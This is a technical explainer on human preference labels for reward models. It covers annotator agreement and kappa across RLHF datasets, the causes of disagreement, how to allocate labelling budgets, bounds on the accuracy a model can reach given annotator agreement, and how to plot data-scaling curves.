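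Ziegler and colleagues' agreement rates look even lower, but their labelers chose the best of four responses, so chance agreement was 25%. On summaries of Reddit posts, labelers agreed with each other 46% of the time and two of the researchers agreed 61% of the time. These rates give kappas of 0.28 and 0.48, which would correspond to 64% and 74% agreement in a two-way choice. This conversion is rough, because kappas from tasks with different numbers of options aren't strictly comparable. It puts the researchers close to the 73% that Stiennon and colleagues later measured among themselves on Reddit summaries, and the labelers well below the 72% for Stiennon and colleagues' labelers. Ziegler and colleagues had asked Scale for very fast turnaround, whereas Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers closely and gave them regular feedback, which probably explains a large part of the improvement.

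The table below collects these rates, with kappas calculated from the formula above. (The main text of Ziegler and colleagues gives 38% and 46% as agreement between authors and labelers. The table follows their more detailed appendix, where these are the rates between labelers.)

| Project | Who agreed with whom | Options | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Labelers with each other | 2 | 72% | 0.44 |
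| | Labelers with researchers | 2 | 77% | 0.54 |
| | Researchers with each other | 2 | 73% | 0.46 |
| InstructGPT | Training labelers with each other | 2 | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| | Separate labelers with each other | 2 | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Anthropic's assistant | Researchers with crowdworkers | 2 | about 63% | 0.26 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Labelers with each other | 4 | 46% | 0.28 |
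| | Authors with each other | 4 | 61% | 0.48 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, cheerful story continuations | Labelers with each other | 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
| | Authors with each other | 4 | 62% | 0.49 |

Agreement figures for some newer datasets are much higher, but they need careful interpretation. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.890 overall and between 0.857 and 0.897 for the four subsets. A weighted kappa penalises large differences in strength of preference more than small ones, so it can't be converted into an agreement rate. More importantly, Wang and colleagues calculated it after removing some of the disagreement. Three to five annotators rated each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). The team kept the three ratings closest to each other and dropped the pair if those differed by more than 2.

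If five annotators rate a pair −2, −1, +1, +2 and +2, the three closest ratings are +1, +2 and +2. The pair then enters the dataset with a unanimous preference for the second response, although two of the five annotators preferred the first. This procedure may well produce better training labels, but kappa computed from the remaining ratings doesn't measure how often two annotators would agree.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual annotations in two datasets and kept the pairs with high disagreement. The weighted kappa was 0.389 for HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset, and 0.268 for MultiPref, which has four annotators for each of about 10,000 pairs. Wang and colleagues report 0.878 for the filtered version of HelpSteer2's preference data. Filtering may not explain the whole gap between the two HelpSteer2 figures, because Zhang and colleagues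 inferred preferences from separate helpfulness scores, while the filtered dataset used direct comparisons.

Zhang and colleagues also count the response pairs on which annotators preferred different responses, excluding those where every preference was slight or a tie. These disagreements made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. Subtracting these percentages from 100% does not give the agreement rate, because a response pair can count as divided when only one of four annotators dissents, even though half of the pairings of annotators still agree.

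### Why annotators disagree

Some disagreement comes from slips, such as misreading a response or missing a factual error, and some comes from instructions that don't settle a trade-off. Stiennon and colleagues give an example with two summaries of a Reddit post by someone anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. One summary wrongly reported that the writer had doubts about trying on dresses, while the other was accurate but missed the main point of the post. Four labelers preferred the first and three the second. The instructions listed accuracy and capturing the essence of the post as separate criteria and gave more weight to essence, but told labelers that there were no fixed rules for trading one against another.

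Prompts can also be ambiguous. One prompt in Zhang and colleagues' data asks the assistant to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response describes the server, and the other shows a command prompt and waits for input. Both are reasonable, so an annotator's choice depends on what they think the user wanted.

Finally, people have different tastes. To see how common each cause is, Zhang and colleagues studied 100 divided pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories. Three of them then classified 50 more pairs from each. A pair could have several causes:

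| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Factual and other errors | 14% | 24% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences, and that annotator error plays a smaller part. The categories make this plausible, but they inferred the causes by reading the examples, and a visible difference in length does not prove that length decided anyone's vote. They also agreed only moderately on the causes themselves, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. (Krippendorff's alpha, which can give partial credit when two people's lists of causes overlap, was 0.68 and 0.62.)

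Annotators' own explanations point less clearly to style. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) used a language model to classify the reasons annotators wrote for their choices, and only 5.9% mentioned style. This doesn't refute Zhang and colleagues, because the guidelines told annotators to focus on substance and the analysis counted length separately from style. Formatting may also sway people who don't mention it.

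People often choose differently when they judge a close pair again, as the three-day repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* showed, so their disagreements over such pairs often don't reflect stable tastes. Stiennon and colleagues' researchers reached 95% agreement after discussion, which also suggests that many disagreements come from overlooked details or unsettled standards. But discussion can also lead people to conform, so this agreement doesn't prove that the original differences were mistakes.

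When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority choice of three labelers, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%. It would have risen to 81% if every pair had been equally hard and the labelers had disagreed with the researchers independently of one another. The smaller gain suggests that disagreement was concentrated on certain pairs, where extra votes help less.

A team can investigate the causes of disagreement in its own data. It can ask some annotators to judge the same pairs again after a few weeks to measure how consistent each person is. It can also rewrite an unclear instruction and send the pairs to new annotators to see whether the wording caused the disagreement. If the team has stored annotator identities, it can check whether some people reliably choose the shorter response, which would be good evidence of a stable preference.

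### More pairs or more votes per pair

Labelling a pair a second time costs about as much as labelling a new one, because the annotator still has to read the prompt and both responses. The best way to split a budget between repeat labels and new pairs depends on what the labels are for.

For deciding which of two reward models is more accurate, one label on each of many pairs is usually best. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove this for two-way choices when the budget is large enough, and a search over nearly five billion combinations of settings found the same for small budgets. Suppose the correct answer is the one most annotators would give, a single label is correct with probability q, and the better model is truly more accurate by ε. If label errors are independent of the models' errors, the expected difference in measured accuracy is

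expected difference = (2q − 1) × ε

With q = 0.8, the difference is 0.6ε. A majority of three labels is correct about 90% of the time and raises the difference to 0.79ε, a factor of 1.32. Using the same number of labels on three times as many pairs, with one label each, leaves the difference at 0.6ε but reduces the random error by a factor of √3, or 1.73. A majority of three can never increase the difference by more than a factor of 1.5, so it is better to label more pairs.

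Dorner and Hardt list some exceptions. Single labels can do worse if their errors systematically favour the worse model, if majority voting improves labels mostly where the better model is right, or if new items are expensive even before anyone labels them. The last exception could apply to a team with few real user prompts.

Many votes per pair are better for testing whether a model predicts the full split of opinion. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated comparisons between two models using the patterns of disagreement in datasets on toxicity, chatbot safety, offensiveness and job-related tweets. One simulated model drew its answers from the same distribution as people, and the other from a distorted version. For every dataset, at least one metric could reliably distinguish the models with a total of 1,000 labels or fewer, and the smallest sufficient total almost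 always included more than ten labels per item. Extra labels per item helped most with metrics that compare whole distributions. None of these datasets contains preferences between responses, but the result should also apply to calibration tests, since one vote is little evidence of whether opinion on a pair splits 73 to 27 or 95 to 5.

For training, the evidence is mixed on whether to relabel old examples or add new ones. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, added controlled errors to the labels of handwritten digits and found that relabelling became more important than adding examples as the noise increased. However, Dorner and Hardt cite experiments in which adding examples worked better for fine-tuning modern language models under realistic label noise. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison to get as many labelled comparisons as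 possible.

Measuring the agreement rate requires at least two votes per pair, but the exact number above two matters little. The figures below assume an agreement rate of 72% and that the share of annotators who prefer a given response follows a symmetric beta distribution, with pairs ranging from near-unanimous to evenly split.

| Votes per pair | Pairs | Total labels | Standard error of the agreement rate |
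|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 750 | 1,500 | 1.6 points |
| 3 | 500 | 1,500 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 300 | 1,500 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 150 | 1,500 | 1.7 |

Three votes per pair is a sensible default because it also provides a majority label. A team with 2,000 held-out pairs could collect one label for each and two more for a random 500, for a total of 3,000 labels. The annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes per pair, and each pair cost $0.10 to $0.70. At those prices, the 1,000 extra labels would cost between $100 and $700. Pairs that need an expert or a long read would cost much more.

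## From agreement to the highest accuracy a model can reach

A model's accuracy can exceed the rate at which annotators agree with each other, though researchers often treat that rate as the upper limit. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer the first response in a pair and 20% prefer the second. Two annotators drawn at random both choose the first 64% of the time and both choose the second 4% of the time, so they agree 68% of the time. A model that always scores the first response higher matches a random annotator 80% of the time, because its ranking always follows the majority, while either of the two annotators may be in the minority.

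### The ceiling for predicting one annotator

Suppose the test compares the model with one new annotator per pair. For each pair, let p be the share of the annotator population that would prefer the first response. The one-sidedness of opinion on that pair is

c = |2p − 1|

The difference c between the two camps' shares is 0 when opinion splits evenly, 0.6 when it splits 80 to 20, and 1 when everyone agrees. The larger camp's share is (1 + c)/2 and the smaller camp's is (1 − c)/2.

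Two annotators agree if both come from the larger camp or both from the smaller one. Squaring the two shares and adding them gives (1 + c²)/2. Averaging over all pairs, with E[ ] standing for the average, gives the agreement rate:

A = (1 + E[c²]) / 2

The best a model can do on any pair is to favour the larger camp's response, which matches a new annotator with probability (1 + c)/2. The average over all pairs is the agreement ceiling:

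C = (1 + E[c]) / 2

The two formulas differ only in the square. Since c lies between 0 and 1, squaring it never makes it larger, so the ceiling is at least as high as the agreement rate. There is also a limit in the other direction, because the average of a set of numbers is never more than the square root of their average square. The average square is 2A − 1, so

A ≤ C ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

The quantity under the square root is the kappa for balanced two-way choices. When annotators agree 73% of the time, kappa is 0.46, its square root is 0.68, and the highest accuracy a model can reach is between 73% and 84%.

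Each end of this range corresponds to a different pattern of disagreement. At the lower end, annotators are unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the other 54%. Two annotators agree on all of the first group and half of the second, or 73% of pairs overall. A model's accuracy can't exceed 73% either, because nothing predicts a new annotator's choice on an evenly split pair. At the upper end, opinion on every pair splits 84 to 16. Two annotators still agree 73% of the time, but a model that always picks the more popular response is right 84% of the time.

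Real datasets probably fall between these extremes. If the splits follow a symmetric beta distribution, with some pairs near-unanimous, some close to even and many in between, 73% agreement implies an accuracy ceiling of about 80%.

| Agreement rate | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 72.4% |
| 65% | 65% | 77.4% |
| 70% | 70% | 81.6% |
| 75% | 75% | 85.4% |
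| 80% | 80% | 88.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 94.7% |

The range of possible ceilings is widest, at 12.5 points, when the agreement rate is 62.5%. Many preference datasets have agreement rates near this, so the agreement rate often gives only a rough estimate of the ceiling. For InstructGPT's labelers, whose agreement rate was 72.6%, the ceiling is between 72.6% and 83.6%. The reward models, with an accuracy of 72.4%, may therefore have been almost at the ceiling or as much as 11 points below it.

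### Models that exceed the agreement rate

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, tested the common belief with simulations. Two simulated annotators labelled items as positive or negative, with a probability that depended on a single number attached to each item. Each annotator labelled half of a 1,000-item training set, and both labelled the same 100 test items. A simple classifier trained on the combined labels agreed with the annotators at a kappa of about 0.35, while the annotators agreed with each other at 0.16. This is possible under the bound above because, with balanced labels, a kappa of 0.16 between annotators permits a kappa of up to 0.40 (the square root of 0.16) between an annotator and the best possible model.

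Richie and colleagues then made the simulation less favourable to the model. They gave the annotators different thresholds, varied how consistently they judged, hid from the model some of the information the annotators used, and in half the runs made the model's answers random. The model still did better than the annotators' agreement rate in 46 of 54 settings. It fell short mostly when it lacked important information and also answered randomly. Different thresholds increased its advantage, because the model learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than the annotators were to each other.

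Richie and colleagues cite an earlier survey that found 20 real systems, in six papers, that scored higher than the agreement between annotators. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts agreed with one another on 92.6% of annotations and with a language model's annotations on 95.7%. With two-way labels and 92.6% agreement, the accuracy ceiling can be as high as 96.2%, so the 95.7% needs no special explanation.

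Some researchers still believe that annotator agreement limits how accurate a model can be. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) had people and models label the outcomes of scientific questions, for example as answered or not addressed. The human annotators' kappa was 0.17, which the paper describes as a cap on everything else. Yet every model in the study agreed with the expert annotator more than the human annotators agreed with each other. Such low agreement is a good reason to distrust the labels, and the paper sensibly proposes redesigning them, but it doesn't cap the models at 0.17. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of agreement metrics, also questions the limit, citing evidence that models can judge some qualities of text at least as reliably as people.

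Psychometricians have long used a similar square root. A predictor's correlation with a noisy rating can't exceed the square root of the rating's reliability, where reliability is the correlation between two independent sets of ratings. Researchers call this limit a noise ceiling. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured a noise ceiling of 0.737 for people's ratings of how safe streets look. Their classifier's correlation with the ratings was 0.262, far below the ceiling.

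A model that exceeds the agreement rate may only be good at predicting what most people will say, rather than a better judge than they are. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) studies the harder question of whether a model is more accurate than the average annotator when nobody knows the true answers. Two annotators agree whenever both are right. If one being right doesn't make the other less likely to be right, the probability that both are right is at least the square of their average accuracy. Average accuracy therefore can't exceed the square root of the agreement rate, which is 85% when the agreement rate is 73%.

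Xu and colleagues show that a model's true accuracy is at least its rate of agreement with the annotators' combined label, provided that when that label is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than to repeat the mistake. If this lower limit is above √A, the model is more accurate than the average annotator. Several models for classifying sentiment and for judging whether one sentence follows from another passed this test.

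The proviso is hard to accept for a reward model. With only two options, it requires the model to be right in more than half of the cases where most annotators are wrong, even though the model learned from annotators like them. If annotators tend to prefer confident but false answers, the model will probably learn to prefer them too. Where the choice is a matter of taste, there may be no true answer to measure accuracy against.

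### Narrowing the range with more labels

A third label per pair doesn't help locate the ceiling within its range. The probability that two annotators agree is 1 − 2E[p(1 − p)], and the probability that three all agree is 1 − 3E[p(1 − p)]. Both depend on the same average, so the first determines the second. At an agreement rate of 73%, three annotators are unanimous on 59.5% of pairs, however disagreement varies between pairs. The third label makes the estimate of the agreement rate more precise but adds no information about that variation.

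A fourth label does carry such information. Four annotators split two against two on a share of pairs equal to

S = 6 × E[p²(1 − p)²]

S depends on the spread of p as well as on the agreement rate. At 73% agreement, S is 20.3% if every pair is either unanimous or evenly split, and 10.9% if all pairs are equally contested. With 500 pairs, the standard error of S is less than 2 points, so a team can easily tell these two cases apart.

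Intermediate values of S narrow the range. They determine the average of c⁴:

E[c⁴] = 8S/3 + 4A − 3

A standard inequality (Hölder's) then raises the lower limit:

C ≥ (1 + √(E[c²]³ / E[c⁴])) / 2

The ceiling is at this lower limit when some pairs are evenly split and the rest all have the same level of disagreement. For the same A and S, it is highest when some pairs are unanimous and the rest all have the same level of disagreement. If 15.4% of pairs split two against two, as they would under the beta distribution, the range for the ceiling at 73% agreement narrows from 73–84% to 77–82%. Three votes per pair are enough to measure agreement, but a team that wants to narrow the range for the ceiling should collect four or five on its repeated pairs.

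A simpler method is to predict each annotator's choice from the majority of the others who judged the same pair, choosing at random if they tie. No method of predicting annotators can have an expected accuracy above the ceiling, so this one's accuracy gives a lower limit on the ceiling. With one other annotator, its accuracy equals the agreement rate. The same is true with two, because choosing at random when they disagree amounts to following one of them at random. With three others and 73% agreement, accuracy rises to 79% if all pairs are equally contested and stays at 73% if every pair is unanimous or evenly split. As the number of annotators grows, its accuracy approaches the ceiling.

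### A worked example from summarisation

Stiennon and colleagues report the figures needed for this calculation. For pairs of summaries from each of three policies, they measured how often a labeler agreed with another labeler, with the majority of an ensemble of labelers, and with their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model. Each ensemble had at least three members and excluded the labeler being compared with it. The last column below shows the result of applying the square-root formula to the first column of figures, and the margins are single standard errors.

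| Source of both summaries | Labeler with labeler | Labeler with ensemble | Labeler with reward model | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, 1.3 billion parameters | 68.6% ± 1.7 | 74.4% ± 2.0 | 70.8% ± 1.8 | 80.5% |
| Supervised model, 6.7 billion parameters | 70.8% ± 2.6 | 73.1% ± 2.9 | 69.7% ± 1.1 | 82.2% |
| Policy trained on human feedback, 6.7 billion parameters | 60.4% ± 5.9 | 66.0% ± 7.6 | 62.3% ± 2.1 | 72.8% |

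In the first row, the ceiling is at least about 74.4%, based on the ensemble, and at most 80.5%, based on the agreement rate. An error of 1.7 points in the agreement rate moves the upper limit by 1.4 points. The reward model's accuracy of 70.8% is above the agreement rate but below this range, so the model appears to predict a labeler's choices slightly better than another labeler does and to have 4 to 10 points left to gain.

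The model is 2.2 points above the single labeler and 3.6 points below the ensemble. If the errors were independent, these differences would have standard errors of 2.5 and 2.7 points, so chance could explain either one. The two comparisons share some labels, which may make the true standard errors smaller, but the published figures don't show by how much.

The ensemble's result also suggests that the ceiling would be near 80% if all pairs were equally contested and each ensemble had exactly three labelers. Under those assumptions, the majority would predict another labeler's choice 74.4% of the time, which matches the observed figure. However, some ensembles may have had more than three members, and larger ensembles could reach 74.4% with a lower ceiling.

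The third row helps explain why the reward model was only 62% accurate on a trained policy's summaries. Labelers agreed with each other on only about 60% of these pairs, and the highest accuracy a model can reach on them is probably below 73%. Much of the drop from 71% may therefore be because these pairs are harder to judge, but the agreement rate has a standard error of almost 6 points, which is too large to estimate how much.

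### When the reference label is a majority vote

The ceiling also depends on the reference label. Suppose again that every pair splits 84 to 16. A model that always picks the more popular response scores 84% against single annotators but 93% against majorities of three (0.84³ + 3 × 0.84² × 0.16), because a majority of three takes the more popular side more often than one annotator does.

The increase is smaller if disagreement is concentrated on some pairs, and disappears if annotators split evenly on every contested pair. The table shows the ceiling for three patterns of disagreement, all with an agreement rate of 73%.

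| Pattern of disagreement | One annotator | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46% of pairs unanimous, 54% evenly split | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Beta distribution | 80% | 86% | 88% |
| Every pair split 84 to 16 | 84% | 93% | 97% |

The agreement rate is therefore an even less precise guide to the ceiling when labels are decided by majority vote. For Lv and colleagues' research reports, which were labelled by majority vote among three annotators with an agreement rate of 71.4%, the ceiling could be anywhere from 71.4% to 92.1%. Their scoring method had covered nearly three quarters of the distance from chance to the ceiling if the ceiling is 71.4%, but only 37% if it is 92.1%.

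### Ceilings that count a vote twice

Researchers often estimate a ceiling by checking how often individual annotators match the majority. This estimate is wrong if each annotator's own vote counts towards that majority. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026; unrelated to Baig and colleagues' benchmark of research proposals with the same name) shows how large the error can be. Two groups of five professional designers ranked AI-generated graphic designs from four image models on nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony, with 80 prompts for each criterion. This gives 4,320 pairs of designs with five votes each.

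Zhu and colleagues describe their main ceiling as the accuracy of one designer against the majority of the other four. Their formula, however, divides the larger number of votes by five, so it includes the designer's own vote. On a 3–2 pair the formula gives 60%, but a true leave-one-out calculation gives 30%. Removing one of the three majority voters leaves a 2–2 tie, so the other four predict that designer's vote half of the time. Removing one of the two minority voters leaves a 3–1 majority against that designer, so the other four never predict the vote correctly.

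| Votes | Share of pairs | Published formula | True leave-one-out | Agreement between two designers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4–1 | 36.1% | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| 3–2 | 46.6% | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| All pairs | 100% | 74.1% | 60.2% | 57.6% |
| Five designers tossing coins | | 68.75% | 50% | 50% |

The last row shows the problem most clearly. If all five designers chose by tossing coins, the published formula would still give 68.75%, although no model could predict their choices better than chance. The dataset's 74.1%, only about 5 points higher, is the score of a predictor that has already seen all five votes and has to guess which one the test will use.

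Zhu and colleagues' second ceiling assumes perfect accuracy on 5–0 and 4–1 pairs and chance accuracy on 3–2 pairs, which gives 76.7%. It has the same weakness as the first, since it would again be 68.75% if the designers voted by tossing coins. A 4–1 vote can easily arise by chance when opinion is nearly even.

The vote counts support better estimates. The simple bounds put the ceiling for predicting one new designer's vote between 60.2% and 69.5%, and the method for four or more labels narrows this to between 63% and 69%. But Zhu and colleagues score their models against the majority of five, and for that label the same method gives a ceiling between 70% and 81%. These ranges ignore sampling error and treat the designers as a random sample of a larger population. Both published ceilings fall inside the 70–81% range, so the main conclusion still holds that the best model trained on the data,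 which reached 61.1%, could still improve a lot. Zhu and colleagues also advise treating any accuracy above 78% as a likely sign of leaked data, which may be slightly too strict.

Counting votes twice does distort their analysis of the 3–2 pairs. The model's accuracy there was 60.2%, and they conclude that it predicts the majority as well as a randomly chosen designer. But a designer in the group matches the majority 60% of the time because three of the five votes make up that majority. A designer from outside the group would match it at most 57.6% of the time, so the model was slightly better than an outside designer on these pairs. Its main weakness was on unanimous pairs, where it was right only 65.3% of the time, against a ceiling of about 90% or more.

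The problem shrinks slowly as the number of votes per pair grows. Annotators who voted by coin toss would appear to match the majority 75% of the time with three votes and about 60% with fifteen.

Even when measured correctly, a person's agreement with the majority isn't a ceiling for models, because that person's own noise lowers it. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, used the correlation between single raters and the combined ratings as an upper bound for language models that judge text. On one dataset, about generated recipes, the bound was 0.65 and GPT-4o reached 0.78. Including each rater in the combined rating raises such a bound, while using a single noisy person as the predictor lowers it, so the result can be too high or too low.

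### Keeping the two sets of annotators apart

Splitting the annotators into separate groups ensures that no vote counts towards both of the majorities being compared. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for preferences between clips of synthetic speech. In the TTS-HP dataset, 15 listeners compared each pair of clips from four commercial systems. The researchers randomly split the listeners into two halves and took the majority vote in each. The two majorities agreed on 53% of pairs, barely more than chance. In BVCC, an older dataset in which many clips have audible defects, they agreed on 81%.

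This result suggests a lower ceiling than 76.4%, the paper's main human ceiling for TTS-HP. The 76.4% is the share of listeners who agree with the majority, measured only on pairs with a clear majority. The paper tests its models on all pairs with a winner. A split-half agreement of 53% suggests a ceiling of roughly 67% against the majority of all 15 listeners if every pair is equally contested, and generally less if some pairs are more contested than others. The best single model scored 52.8%, which is at most about 14 points below this ceiling, compared with 24 points below the paper's.

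On BVCC, Asonitis and colleagues put the human ceiling at 88.7%, yet three models exceeded it, the best with 90.9%. This is possible because the ceiling is how often one listener matches the majority, and a good model can match the majority more often than one listener does.

Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, divides each item's annotators into two groups, using the first to estimate the ceiling and the second to score the classifier. If the same few votes were used for both, the ceiling would fit the noise in those votes and be misleading. When the number of annotators is odd, the extra one goes to the first group because estimating the ceiling is harder.

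This leaves fewer votes for each job, and with few votes the estimate depends heavily on the statistical method. Inoshita studied GoEmotions, a collection of texts each labelled for emotion by an average of 3.4 annotators. The simplest method treats the observed vote shares as the true ones. For seven emotion categories, it gave an accuracy ceiling of 74% against a randomly chosen annotator. A method that corrects for small samples gave 61%, about the same as the accuracy of the classifier under test. The first result suggests that the classifier could improve by 13 points, and the second that it could not improve at all.

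After further adjustments for annotator error, the estimated share of the classifier's mistakes that no model could avoid ranged from 38% to 103%. A share above 100% is impossible, so at least some of the estimates must be wrong. Inoshita concludes only that at least about a third of the mistakes were unavoidable. For comparisons between two responses, the simplest method is the same as the formula published in *TASTE*, so it also overestimates the ceiling. A team with only a few votes per pair should report a range for the ceiling instead of a single number.

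### What the bounds assume

The bounds assume that annotators judge each pair independently. If they discuss pairs or see one another's choices, the agreement rate can exceed the ceiling. For example, if everyone copies the first person to answer, the annotators agree 100% of the time, but a model must still predict that first person's choice, and it can be right at most 80% of the time on a pair where opinion splits 80 to 20.

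The votes used to estimate the ceiling must also come from the same population of annotators as the reference labels. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, labelers agreed with researchers on 77.7% (±2.1) of the pairs from the smaller supervised model, but with each other on only 68.6% (±1.7). If labelers and researchers were one population judging the same pairs, these rates would differ only by chance. The researchers may have judged more consistently, or the pairs they labelled may have been easier. Either way, the labelers' agreement rate is the wrong basis for a ceiling when researchers supply the reference labels. The reward model matched the researchers 78.0% (±3.9) of the time, 7 points more than it matched the labelers.

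Finally, the bounds assume that the model can't infer who is judging. Suppose half of all annotators always prefer the longer response and half always prefer the shorter one. Opinion on every pair is evenly split, so two random annotators agree 50% of the time and the ceiling is 50%. A model that knew which group the annotator belonged to could be right every time.

*Annotators vs. Tasks* (2022), a blog post, describes experiments in which models became more accurate when given the annotator's identity, and could recognise the people who had labelled the most data. A reward model normally receives only the prompt and the response, but the prompt may be enough if annotators write their own prompts and have recognisable styles or favourite topics. The relevant p is then the share of preferences among people who would write such a prompt, so the true ceiling can be higher than the bound calculated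 from everyone's agreement. Testing on annotators who supplied no training data prevents the model from using what it has learned about particular people, but it can still use links between how people write and what they prefer.

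## Training on growing numbers of comparisons and plotting the curve

The agreement ceiling supplies the horizontal band on the plot. A team can produce the curve itself in six steps.

1. Fix the development set, the test set and the reference label before any training, and remove every held-out prompt from the training pool.
2. Shuffle the remaining prompts. Take prompts from the top of the list until they supply 1,000 comparisons, then continue down the list to 2,000, 4,000 and so on up to 64,000. Each subset then contains all the smaller ones.
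3. Train a new reward model on each subset, always from the same starting checkpoint. Don't carry on training the model from the previous size.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new shuffles and new random seeds, for example five times.
5. Score all the finished models on the test set. Plot the mean accuracy at each size, with an interval, against the number of comparisons on a logarithmic axis.
6. Add a band for the estimated range of the agreement ceiling, and a separate line for the agreement rate.

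The seven subsets add up to 127,000 comparisons, so running the procedure once takes about twice as much computing as the largest run alone, but no extra training labels.

### Shuffles and seeds

Nesting the subsets makes the gain from one size to the next easier to measure. If the sets of 1,000 and 2,000 comparisons had no overlap, part of the difference in accuracy would come from one set happening to contain better examples. The drawback is that an unusually high number of careless labels in the first 1,000 comparisons affects the whole curve, because those comparisons make up half of the next subset and a quarter of the one after. Averaging over several shuffles removes most of this effect.

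Repeated shuffles capture less of the sampling variation at the largest sizes, because the subsets overlap more. If the pool holds 64,000 comparisons, two random subsets of 32,000 share about half their comparisons, and two subsets of 64,000 are identical. For a simple average, the variance between subsets of size n from a pool of size N is the variance between fresh samples multiplied by 1 − n/N. Something similar probably holds for trained models. The intervals therefore narrow towards the right of the plot, even if a newly collected set of 64,000 comparisons would give a noticeably different result.

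Random subsets of every size include labels from nearly all the annotators, so the curve estimates how much more labels from the current team would improve accuracy. A team that plans to hire can plot a second curve, adding all the labels from one or more new annotators at each step and testing the reward model on comparisons labelled by annotators who supplied no training data.

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained with five seeds and plotted 95% intervals bootstrapped from the five results to show how much results varied between runs. This is a good format, but bootstrapping so few results makes the intervals too narrow. If the five accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, a t interval extends 0.6 points either side of the mean, and the bootstrapped interval only about 0.4. Neither interval includes the sampling error of the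 test set, which every point on the curve shares.

The curve should show the mean of the runs, not the best run. Plotting the best run distorts the curve's shape when some data sizes have more seeds than others. This happens even if a team picks the best run on a development set, because some seeds really are better. If the true accuracies of different seeds have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of ten seeds is on average about 0.35 points better than the best of three. That is a third of what Stiennon and colleagues gained from doubling the data.

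### What to hold fixed and what to retune

The base model, its size, the starting checkpoint, the loss and the rules for filtering comparisons should stay the same at every point on the curve. The starting checkpoint matters because it may already have learned from other comparisons. In its helpful and harmless assistant project, Anthropic trained its reward models on comparisons built from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia before training them on its crowdworkers' judgements. A model trained this way should need fewer human comparisons to reach a given accuracy, so its curve isn't comparable with that of a model without the earlier training.

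The learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the model's weights, may need to change with the number of comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues used batches of 64 comparisons and went through the data once. With that setup, a model gets 1,000 updates from 64,000 comparisons but only 16 from 1,000. A learning rate that works well over 1,000 updates may hardly change the model in 16.

If a team tunes the learning rate only on the full dataset, the points for small subsets will be too low and the curve too steep. If it tunes only on a small subset, the points for larger datasets will be too low, and the curve may look flat when more data would have helped. The best learning rate can also depend on model size. Stiennon and colleagues' best rate for their 1.3-billion-parameter reward model was three times the best rate for their 6.7-billion-parameter model.

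Trying seven learning rates at all seven sizes would take as much compute as 14 runs on the full data. Tuning only at 1,000, 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons, and interpolating the learning rate for the sizes in between, would reduce that to about eight full runs.

The number of passes through the data also needs tuning. Meta used a single pass to train the reward models for its Llama 2 chat models because longer training could lead to overfitting. With only 1,000 comparisons, a second or third pass may help.

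Tuning on a large development set can inflate the measured accuracy of models trained on the fewest comparisons. If a team trains on 1,000 comparisons but chooses its settings with another 2,000, the result overstates what someone with only 1,000 labels could achieve.

### Cheaper ways to get the points

Some published curves don't come from separate runs. The table compares the usual methods, measuring cost by the number of comparisons processed in training.

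| Method | Cost of a curve from 1,000 to 64,000 | What changes besides the amount of data |
|---|---|---|
| A separate run for each random subset | 127,000 | Little, if every size gets the same tuning effort |
| Checkpoints from a single run | 64,000 | Progress through the learning-rate schedule |
| A new run each time a batch of labels arrives | 127,000 | Annotators, prompts and the models that wrote the responses |

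Anthropic's assistant project took each curve from a single training run. During the first pass through the data, every comparison is new, so the model's accuracy after 8,000 comparisons gives the curve's point at 8,000. The method stops working on the second pass, because the comparisons repeat.

The main difficulty is the learning-rate schedule. Many training runs, including those of Stiennon and colleagues, lower the learning rate gradually so that the model settles at the end. A checkpoint from the middle of such a run has not settled, and it will usually score lower than the final checkpoint of a run planned to stop there. The final checkpoint has settled, so the curve can rise at its right-hand end for a reason unrelated to data. Anthropic kept the learning rate fixed, which avoids this problem, but none of its points benefits from a final reduction, so the whole curve may be lower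 than it would be with separate, fully tuned runs.

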